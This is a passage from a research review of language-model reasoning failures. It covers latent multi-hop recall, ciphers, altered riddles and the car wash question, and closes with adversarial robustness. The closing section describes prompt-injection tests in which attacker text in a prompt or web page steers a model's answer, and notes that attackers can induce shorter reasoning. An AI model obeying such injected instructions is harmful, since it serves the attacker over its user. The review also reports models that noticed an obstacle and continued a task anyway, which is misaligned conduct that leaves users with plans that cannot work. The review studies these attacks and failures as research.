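Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the pairs, the training also included a question combining the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without a chain of thought. For the other 243, it included only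 the separate facts.

The models learned the separate facts almost perfectly. They also did well on combined questions about the 243 chains when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. The two open models assigned the correct cities about the same probability as cities picked at random.

One possible cause is the order in which the network stores the facts. If Russ's marriage is in the twentieth layer and Hay's birthplace is in the tenth, the network has already passed the layer with her birthplace by the time it finds Hay. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be near 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the lower layers on the first facts and higher layers on the second, but this didn't help. An extra training signal that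 rewarded Llama for representing the spouse in its middle layers didn't help either, because Llama didn't learn to do this for new couples.

They got a different result when they invented only one of the two facts. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favorite language. The model had to know from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Over 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20 percent of such questions correctly in a single pass. When asked for the second fact directly, it was right about 65 percent of the time, so it combined a little under a third of the pairs it could have.

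A single pass can therefore compose facts, but it often fails to. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the middle entity causes these failures, because the model has to use it first as the answer to one lookup and then as the subject of another, two roles the model learned separately in training. This is close to the inconsistency that Wang and Sun blame for the reversal curse. It might also explain why Scala works better than Hay, since ordinary text uses "Scala" in both roles many thousands of times. Balesni and colleagues did not test this and leave the difference unexplained.

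Models also did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document. But a model that reads about Russ and Showing together can learn to connect them directly, so it may not be composing the two facts.

More practice doesn't seem to teach small models a general method for combining facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. At all three sizes, the models answered over 90 percent of questions about single facts, but only about 1 percent of questions like "When was X's friend born?"

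Karmim and colleagues then added sentences that combined two facts about some of the people. With the best mixture, the model correctly answered 76 percent of two-step questions about those people when they were absent from the fine-tuning data. For people who had appeared only in plain biographies, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent in every condition. Sentences that named the friend didn't help by themselves. The model needed sentences that left out the friend's name, as the test questions did.

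Karmim and colleagues conclude that varied practice produced associations with particular people. On the simplest neglect view, it should have produced a skill that works for anybody. However, they used small models and only two relationships, and they say they can't rule out a different result from the long, varied documents used to train commercial models.

Models may fail even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt gives three people's birth years, says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks when one of those other people was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50 percent of the time at best, and they lost most of that advantage over guessing when 500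 tokens of other text surrounded the facts.

### Newer models without a chain of thought

Results from these small models don't predict well how the leading ones perform. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt tested models without a chain of thought on questions that combine real facts seldom found together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent. On three-step questions they scored 3.9, 7 and 34 percent, and on four-step questions every model was at or near chance.

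Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5, even though it is the older model. Its score also depended on the choice of facts, rising from 31 to 52 percent on those Greenblatt expected to be better known. The Gemini result is less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer and marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but he sees a small chance that some reasoning was hidden.

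In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle with combining facts in this way. His test was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. Opus 4.5 could also follow two or three links perfectly when the prompt contained all the facts and repeated the problem. The 8-billion-parameter models couldn't reliably follow two.

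In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff gave 43 sets of questions to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and allowed no reasoning before the answer. For each model, they estimated how long a person needs to answer questions that the model gets right half the time. The figure was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and has doubled roughly every year since 2019, though the doubling time has a wide margin of error (167 to 691 days).

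An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the improvement since then came from written reasoning. The detour view would predict this, but single-pass performance also improved, which again counts against a strict version of that view.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra exceeded the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon without a chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes on the same questions, compared with an earlier projection of about seven minutes by 2028. The estimate is rough because Astra answered nearly every question in the set correctly.

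In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of which he made up himself. One chain goes from Einstein's birth city to the longest river there, the last capital down that river, the inventor that capital's airport is named after, the number of letters in his surname, and the element with that atomic number. Subramani also gave the models the same question with the first links filled in.

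| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra (% correct) | GPT-5.6 Sol (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |
| Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The Danube | 70 | 0 |
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens in any of them. Astra still gets worse as the chain gets longer, and Subramani says that people who know the facts could answer such questions in under two minutes. Both models failed every time to decode a short message in which each pair of letters stood for the letter halfway between them. Subramani calls his test unsystematic, and he chose all the questions himself.

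A difference in Astra's design may partly explain this. The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that Astra is partly a looped transformer, according to *An Intelligence That Humans Cannot Read Has Appeared* by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. A looped transformer runs the text through the same layers several times before it writes a token, for example 25 layers four times instead of 100 layers once. SBS adds that OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the report.

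Looping would suit latent composition well. After a first pass through the layers finds the capital city, a second pass can look up its airport, even if the network stores that fact in an early layer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes looping for this purpose and finds that it makes two-step answers much more robust because the layers come to represent an entity in the same way. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can do whatever a deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds.

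Subramani believes the longest path through Astra's network is less than twice as long as GPT-4's, so extra depth alone is an unlikely explanation. He leans toward the explanation that Astra has repeated chances to look up facts. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of those repeated chances from the effects of Astra's other differences, such as its size and training data. If he is right, the failure came from a particular way of arranging layers, and developers could reduce it without giving up next-token prediction.

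### Long puzzles and small slips

Reasoning models can also fail when they are free to write out their reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking*, the 2025 Apple paper that Bubeck dismissed, reported a "complete accuracy collapse" on puzzles above a certain size. Puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi suit such tests because a researcher can make them longer without changing the rules. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

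A model's final score can collapse even when it knows the method. If it makes each move correctly with probability p and never notices its mistakes, it solves a puzzle of n moves with probability pⁿ. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, so a model that is 99.9 percent accurate per move succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36 percent.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
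|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0% | 4% |

A graph of the third column would seem to show a collapse between eight and twelve disks, although the model's accuracy on each move does not change.

Replies to the Apple paper also objected that some puzzles needed more output than the models could write and that others had no solution. At five tokens per move, the full list of moves for a fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi takes more than 160,000 tokens, and a model that runs out of room gets a zero even if it knows the procedure. The river-crossing puzzle with jealous couples has no solution for six couples and a boat that holds three, so a test that marks every answer wrong also penalizes a model that correctly says it can't be solved.

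The slips still matter, because a model that goes wrong on two attempts out of three is less reliable than Linzen, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, wants models to be. Quanta Magazine also mentions evidence that models fail at reasoning tasks even when they have the right algorithm and enough computation to run it. Small slips could explain those failures too, because giving a model the procedure doesn't make it copy the position of the disks more accurately.

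Researchers could look at where a model first goes wrong to tell whether it lacks the method or has it and occasionally slips. A model with 99.9 percent accuracy per move makes its first mistake after about a thousand moves on average, while a model without the method should go wrong early, even in small puzzles. Researchers could also show the model positions from the middle of a long solution and ask only for the next move. If it nearly always answers correctly, it has the method but can't follow it for long enough without a mistake.

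The same arithmetic applies to Bubeck's claim that the problem is gone from GPT-5.5 onward. If a newer model makes one mistake in 10,000 moves instead of one in 1,000, its success rate with ten disks rises from 36 to 90 percent, and the old test looks nearly solved. With fifteen disks, the model would still fail almost every time. This fits Kambhampati's idea of an inference horizon, which he thinks Apple's researchers had exposed. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that "it would be interesting to revisit those results". A rerun would support his stronger claim only if it used puzzles well beyond the sizes where the older models failed, left out the unsolvable ones, and gave the models room to write the full solution.

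### Dots in place of words

In the Tower of Hanoi, the content of the written moves seems to matter, because the next move depends on where the disks are. The experiments with strings of dots suggest that on other tasks the words may matter less than the extra tokens.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that Lanham and others replaced the chain of thought with dots in commercial models and saw no benefit. Merrill and his coauthors then showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, but only with training designed for it. Greenblatt later found that recent commercial models benefit from filler text without any such training. His 60 percent for Gemini 3 Pro came from a prompt that put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without them, the model scored 46 percent. On three-step questions, the numbers raised its score from 18 to 34 percent.

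Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models without reasoning training, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | not tested |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
| Give a letter of a name the model must first recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
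| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help, so the model has to process the question before it can use the extra tokens. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones. Qwen 3 480B, another large model, improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

To see what the models were doing at the dots, Brauer and colleagues then read off an answer at each layer, much as Datta and colleagues had done for letter counts. On questions such as tungsten's atomic number plus carbon's, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the question wrong, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled both facts but failed to combine them.

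To check that the model used this information, they copied its internal states at the dots from one question into another. On the one-fact task with 100 dots, this raised the first question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases.

Dots can't replace every kind of written step, though. With a true chain of thought, the model can write down a result from its last layer, and the next pass receives that result at the first layer. Dots give the model more positions to work in parallel, but they don't pass results back this way, so they add no layers. Brauer and colleagues found that in the chains of equations with dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as in an ordinary single pass, only spread over more positions. When the model wrote out the steps, each value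 appeared just before the model wrote it down.

We would expect that timing if the model uses its text as notes, and it limits how far the results with dots and irrelevant steps generalize. A model may get by with meaningless text when a task needs only more room, but in a long series of dependent steps, such as following the five cups, the text has to carry the state from one pass to the next, whether or not a person can read it.

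A chain of thought that raises accuracy may therefore fix the answer for the user without fixing the failure inside the network. Switching off the chain of thought doesn't fully isolate the single pass either. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5, which has had reasoning training, not to reason in words, and showed it examples containing filler. It produced the filler itself in 71 percent of attempts, and counting to 25 before answering raised its accuracy on the equations from 29 to 46 percent.

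## The pull of probable answers and familiar questions

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. A shift of 13 turns "meet me at noon" into "zrrg zr ng abba", and a shift of 12 turns it into "yqqf yq mf zaaz". To decode either message, you move every letter back by the size of the shift, so anyone who can decode one can decode the other.

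A cipher that shifts each letter by 13, which people use online to hide hints and spoilers, is more than 100 times as common in internet text as one that shifts each letter by 12, according to *Embers of Autoregression*. So if a model can decode the first but not the second, the difficulty of the procedure is unlikely to be the reason. These ciphers are also a good test of what reasoning adds, because a model with a chain of thought can decode both the same way, one letter at a time.

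### Probable sentences and common shifts

McCoy and colleagues ran their original cipher tests on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. They kept the shift at 13 and varied how probable the hidden message was. Some messages were ordinary questions, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Others were jumbles, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the probable messages and 13 percent of the improbable ones.

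On sentences with a single unlikely word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a likelier sentence more often than the correct one. In one message, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote that the names were changed. The Bayesian argument predicts this kind of error, in which a likelier word replaces the correct one, such as "time" for "lime".

The same thing happened in tasks that didn't involve deciphering. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53 percent when it wasn't. When it had to swap each article with the word before it, the corresponding figures were 83 and 2 percent. When it counted the words in a list, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the right number is in text (0.84) than with how large the number is (0.70), and it counted lists of 30 words more accurately than lists of 29.

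To measure how a task's frequency affects accuracy, the researchers tested GPT-4 on Caesar ciphers with every shift from 1 to 25. It decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3 percent with any other shift. Those three shifts are the most common in a large sample of web text. People often use a shift of 1 to explain the cipher, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3.

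A shift of 13 also has the advantage that moving forward or back leads to the same letter, so a model that goes in the wrong direction still gets the right answer. But this doesn't explain the good results with shifts of 1 and 3, or why GPT-4 failed with a shift of 2. Claude 3 could handle some rare shifts, so it may have learned a more general method, although its accuracy also peaked at 13.

### Accuracy and effort in o1

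McCoy and colleagues repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early version of o1. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable. It was also more accurate on probable answers in three other tasks, and in all four it tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared with o1. The older models did much worse on the rare version of at least some tasks. When o1 made acronyms, it scored 100 percent using the first letter of each word, which is the common version, and 99.9 percent using the second letter, which is rare. It used far more tokens on the rare version.

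Accuracy can't rise above 100 percent, so a model can get the same score on two tasks even if one is much harder for it. The number of tokens has no such limit. If o1 needs a longer chain of thought to collect second letters, that task is probably harder for it, even though it almost always gets the answer right. (Confidence can also reveal what accuracy hides: in *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) changed an irrelevant number in physics problems and saw a small model become less confident in answers that stayed correct.)

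McCoy and colleagues warned that the equal scores might be a ceiling effect, with the test too easy to show a difference, so they made two of the tasks harder. In one, o1 had to sort words all beginning with the letter i, so that it couldn't rely on the first letter. It now did much better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the cipher task, o1 scored about the same on shifts of 12 and 13 when the message was highly probable, but better on 13 when the message was less probable.

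The computation view predicts the extra tokens, because the rare cipher has no more steps than the common one. But a model that has seen a lot of text with a shift of 13 may have memorized the whole alphabet in that code. It would then only have to look up each letter, whereas it would have to count for a shift of 12. The rare task would then take the model more steps, and the result would fit the detour view too. Extra tokens for an improbable message may even be sensible, since someone who decodes a message and gets "jungle of dogs" has good reason to check for a mistake.

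Rare versions of a task didn't always take o1 more tokens than common ones. The counts were almost the same for Pig Latin, sorting, and applying a linear function. So reasoning training may have made some rare tasks about as easy as common ones.

Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) later tested the cipher on 18 models in *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, a study of how to write better prompts. Each model was given 625 seven-letter words to decode, 25 for each shift from 1 to 25. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o decoded 79.5 percent of the words. OpenAI's o3-mini decoded 93.6 percent at its lowest reasoning effort and 98.4 percent at its highest.

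A score of 98.4 percent means only ten errors. Even if all ten came from the rare shifts, o3-mini would still have been about 98 percent accurate on them. But Chen and colleagues used only words from the most probable group, and o1 had also shown little difference between the shifts when messages were highly probable. So their result can't show whether o3-mini is still worse at improbable answers. A full repeat on a model from 2026 would need improbable messages and a token count.

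### Changing the numbers in a family puzzle

People rarely ask chatbots to decode ciphers, but models are similarly unstable on short questions in plain English. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle they call the Alice in Wonderland problem: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

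The test had four versions of the question, each with a different pair of small numbers, and each model answered every version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair and almost always wrong with another, so its average of 48 percent is a poor guide to how it would do on any particular version. GPT-4o averaged 59 percent and Claude 3 Opus 51 percent, while most other models without reasoning training averaged below 40 percent. Asking the model to think carefully didn't remove the large differences between versions.

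The models could solve separate parts of the puzzle. They reliably answered how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total, which is M + 1, the same answer as the full puzzle. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognize the same structure when the numbers changed. This doesn't explain why some pairs of numbers are easier than others. Some versions may be easier because they resemble common text more closely, but testing this would require estimating the probability of each version and its answer.

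The tests of reasoning models used newer versions of the puzzle that were less likely to be in the training data. One version replaced brothers and sisters with male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 percent on this version, but its accuracy still varied sharply when the numbers in the puzzle changed. DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training, did much worse. This suggests that reasoning training raised average accuracy without making the model reliable.

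High scores in mathematics didn't guarantee success either. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94.3 percent on MATH-500, a set of difficult school math problems, but 0.3 percent on the friends puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much steadier, averaging above 70 percent across the newer versions of the puzzle. Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out that these two models' training data included similar questions.

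Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved the original puzzle almost perfectly but did badly on a similar one that had not yet been published. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern after being deliberately trained on the original puzzle, so training on the question could produce Claude's results. But the puzzle became public only in May, about a month before Claude's release, which left little time for it to enter the training data.

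### Riddles without the trick

To test whether models answer a familiar question instead of the one asked, researchers change a detail in a well-known puzzle so that the answer is different. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models solved nearly all the originals, but often repeated the old solution when it no longer fit.

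Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 such puzzles easier. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The solver must decide whether all the chameleons can end up the same color.

Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colors and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colors either stays the same or changes by 3. For every chameleon to end up maroon, the numbers of purple and yellow ones must both reach zero, so they must have started out equal or a multiple of 3 apart. The differences between 13, 15 and 17 are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can never all be the same color.

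Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. Each of the 15 purple chameleons can now meet a yellow one, and all 47 end up maroon. A person can see this without knowing the theory, but the models tended to fail on the easier versions, often by reusing steps from the original solution. The tests included reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

They then kept the logic of the easy puzzles and changed the wording. In one version, football fans replaced the chameleons and switched teams when they met. Every model did better on the reworded puzzles, so the models could solve at least some of the easy problems when the wording didn't resemble the originals. This fits the computation view, because the old wording makes the old answer more probable.

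*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays for three days, and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so Friday is the day he arrived. Across 30 such pairs, with ten attempts at each question, nine models averaged 84.9 percent on the riddles and 50.7 percent on the versions without a trick.

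Some of these errors may come from a reasonable suspicion of a trick, for example when somebody asks how a man can arrive on Friday, stay three days and leave on Monday. Fascendini and colleagues have evidence that memory also plays a part. They gave each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asked it to continue. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. A general suspicion of tricks wouldn't explain why the results varied with how well a model could reproduce a particular riddle.

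The researchers say they collected no answers with reasoning switched on, so their results mostly show how the models respond without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best and usually noticed when there was no trick. But, as with Gemini 3 Pro in Greenblatt's tests, some of its success may have come from reasoning the researchers didn't see.

### The car wash question

When the car wash question first spread, models had no familiar answer to repeat, but the question resembled a common one. People often ask whether to walk or drive somewhere, and for 50 metres the usual answer is to walk. *The Model Says Walk* cites an early test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

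In *The Carwash Test, Part II* (2026), Christopher Horrocks reports 89 runs of the question in consumer chat products up to May, of which 34 failed. He tested GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 in ChatGPT with thinking on and off. The answer was to walk for all four models with thinking off, and to drive for all except GPT-5.4 with it on.

Each of these results comes from a single run, so they support the detour view less clearly than they seem to. With thinking off, the four models also gave the same wrong answer word for word. Horrocks infers that they shared one response path. If so, the four failures may amount to one observation. GPT-5.2 also passed with thinking off in Microsoft Copilot, where Horrocks had told it to use only its own reasoning. Copilot's interface and the added instruction could each have made a difference.

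Another possibility is that the models' training data included the question, though Horrocks says he can't tell whether it did. In April, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that the car had to be driven, but then treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk". In May, after an update, it still labeled the question a riddle but answered correctly. Claude Opus 4.7, which had reportedly failed when Karpathy tried it, passed Horrocks's test in a mode that lets the model control how much it reasons.

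*The Model Says Walk* tested what makes a model choose an answer by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. It compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is close. Both tests used the score s introduced earlier, which is positive when the model favors walking.

If a model understood that the car must be there, the distance shouldn't matter, and its score for the car wash should stay negative. Instead, in all seven models, the score fell with distance in much the same way for both trips:

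s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ,

where d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant shift toward driving. The average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's score for walking to a coffee shop is +8 at 100 metres and +4 at two kilometres, and that δ is −5. The scores for walking to the car wash are then +3 and −1. The model would favor walking by about 20 to 1 at 100 metres, but would favor driving at two kilometres. The need for the car lowers both scores, but at 100 metres the short distance outweighs it.

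The one model that chose to drive, GPT-OSS-120B, followed the same pattern. It only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (+0.9), so a shift of about −2.5 was enough to make it choose driving. Its correct answer isn't good evidence, then, that it had worked out that the car has to be at the car wash.

### When the car can stay at home

A model that answers "drive" whenever a question mentions a car wash would pass the usual test. To catch this, *The Model Says Walk* pairs questions where a hidden requirement applies with nearly identical ones where it doesn't. For example, you can walk to the car wash if you only want to buy a gift card.

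The researchers built 100 pairs and gave them to ten models. The score is S = p_A − p_R, where p_A is the share of answers that respect the requirement when it applies, and p_R is the share that choose the same action when it doesn't. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always says "drive" scores 0.

| Model | Respects the requirement when it applies (p_A) | Chooses the same action when it doesn't apply (p_R) | Score (S) |
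|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it applied one that wasn't there in nearly a fifth of its answers, which is similar to the mistake with the altered riddles. As more people write about the car wash question, "drive" may become the familiar answer that models give too often. But the models made this mistake about equally often with other kinds of requirement, so the popularity of one question can't be the whole explanation.

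The original failure also persisted in the models available in July 2026, tested with their normal reasoning settings. They did worst on questions where something had to be physically present, as the car does at the car wash. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, they said to drive only 46 percent of the time on average.

Wu and colleagues asked models to plan impossible tasks, and their results don't always agree with these. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best score in the table, but it avoided only 14.4 percent of their traps, while the older DeepSeek-R1 avoided 23.8 percent. The formats may explain some of the difference. A question about whether to walk or drive gives the model both options, while a model asked to plan an impossible task has to object without being offered that option.

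Some models noticed the problem and carried on anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0 percent of the questions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.5 percent. Wu and colleagues took some of these cases and asked about the obstacle without the rest of the task, and the models could often identify it. The researchers conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. But they chose cases in which the model had already noticed the problem, so the result can't show that models also have the knowledge when they never mention the obstacle.

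### Whether reasoning removes the pull

Reasoning training seems to leave the pull of a familiar answer in place when a model answers in a single pass, but a chain of thought often seems to overcome it. All seven models in the distance test can write a chain of thought, but six said to walk when the researchers made them answer immediately. The difference between GPT models with thinking on and off also supports this conclusion.

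These results don't show how strong the pull was before reasoning training. A developer could find out by running the distance test on the same base model before and after the training, with immediate answers both times. If training only teaches the model to work through a question before answering, the two curves of score against distance should look alike. If it removes the pull, the score for the car wash should no longer depend on distance, but the score for the coffee shop still should.

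For now, the evidence varies by task. The extra tokens that o1 spent on rare acronyms suggest effort, but its equal use of tokens for sorting in either direction suggests that it had simply become better at the rare version. (The harder sorting test shows that this improvement had limits.)

More reasoning doesn't always help. In *The Model Says Walk*, adding an instruction to think step by step changed the paired scores of four models by at most about 0.01. Some of these models already reason by default, so the instruction may have added little. A chain of thought can also lead a model back to a familiar answer, as DeepSeek-R1's did in April.

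A model may notice the relevant fact and still give the wrong answer. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question 20 times with the question placed inside a long commercial prompt. Seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those recommended driving. Another four recommended driving without mentioning this.

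A model also has to recognize that a question needs effort, which is hard when the question looks easy. Horrocks tried Grok 4.3 in three modes. In the mode where the product sets the thinking time, the model stopped after 2 seconds and answered "walk." In the other two, it thought for 4 and 23 seconds and answered "drive" both times.

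## Whether larger and reasoning models resist adversarial inputs

Unlike the car wash question, which misleads models by accident, an adversarial input is designed to mislead them. In 2023, researchers found that adding meaningless strings of characters to a prompt could change the behaviour of several language models.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the wrong answer or does what the attacker wants. Adversarial tests are harsher than the tests in earlier sections because an attacker is searching for inputs that make the model fail. A model that counts letters correctly in 99 words out of 100 is fairly dependable in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for the one word it gets wrong.

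### Size, with and without defensive training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger models resist attacks better. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained each model to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, and then attacked only the texts it had sorted correctly, so that mistakes it already made wouldn't count as successful attacks.

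Larger models resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack nearly always worked against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to say whether one word is longer than another, which is similar to letter counting. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed.

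Developers can also train a model on attacks directly. Ordinary training looks for the network f with the lowest average loss on inputs x with correct answers y:

average of L(f(x), y).

Adversarial training instead minimizes the loss under the worst change t from some set T of changes that leave the correct answer the same:

average of max L(f(t(x)), y), over all t in T.

Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added the altered texts to its training data, trained it again and repeated the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90 percent to under 20 percent. Further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, although each round took more computation.

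The weak point is the set T, because a developer has to choose it before knowing what attackers will try. Size helps a model generalize from defensive training, up to a point. When Howe and colleagues moved the added text a short way from its position in training, the large models kept most of their protection and the small ones kept less. When they moved it much further, no model resisted reliably.

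Attackers can offset defensive training by using more computation. At every model size Howe and colleagues tested, doubling the computation used for defensive training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2 percent of the time. If each doubling multiplied the attacker's computation by 1.4, an invented figure, then after ten doublings the defender would be using 1,024 times as much computation and the attacker only about 29 times as much. But larger models took more computation to attack even before defensive training, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could gain the advantage if that trend continues. Their evidence comes mostly from small classifiers, so it is a weak guide to chatbots hundreds of times larger.

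### More time to reason

Letting a reasoning model think for longer offers a defence that doesn't require knowing the attack in advance. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer and measured how often attacks worked. They did not train the models against these attacks or warn them.

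In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt, which the attacker controlled. The attacker might try to make it answer 42 whatever the problem was. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any given strength, the success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. The pattern was similar when the model had to answer a question from a web page that also contained instructions from the attacker.

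Longer reasoning did not always help:

- When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, a little more reasoning made the attack more successful at first, apparently because the model needed some computation to do what the attacker wanted. With much more reasoning, the success rate fell again.
- When an automated attacker looked for ways to get information about harmful activities, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame the grading, since much of this information also has harmless uses and the model's policy may allow the answer. This is plausible, but it means that the clearest gains come from artificial tasks.
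- Some prompts made a model reason less, which left it easier to fool. The smaller o1-mini was much more susceptible to this than o1-preview. An operator can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers still succeeded at the highest level, but they needed an average of 22.6 attempts, compared with 11.0 at the lowest level and 15.6 to 16.8 at the three levels in between.

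OpenAI found that longer reasoning made its own models more robust, and *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit in DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and other open models. When attackers had access to the intermediate steps, however, longer reasoning made the models less robust because it gave attackers more to exploit. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If so, a model that is already robust gains more from extra reasoning than a fragile one, and reasoning time can't replace defensive training.

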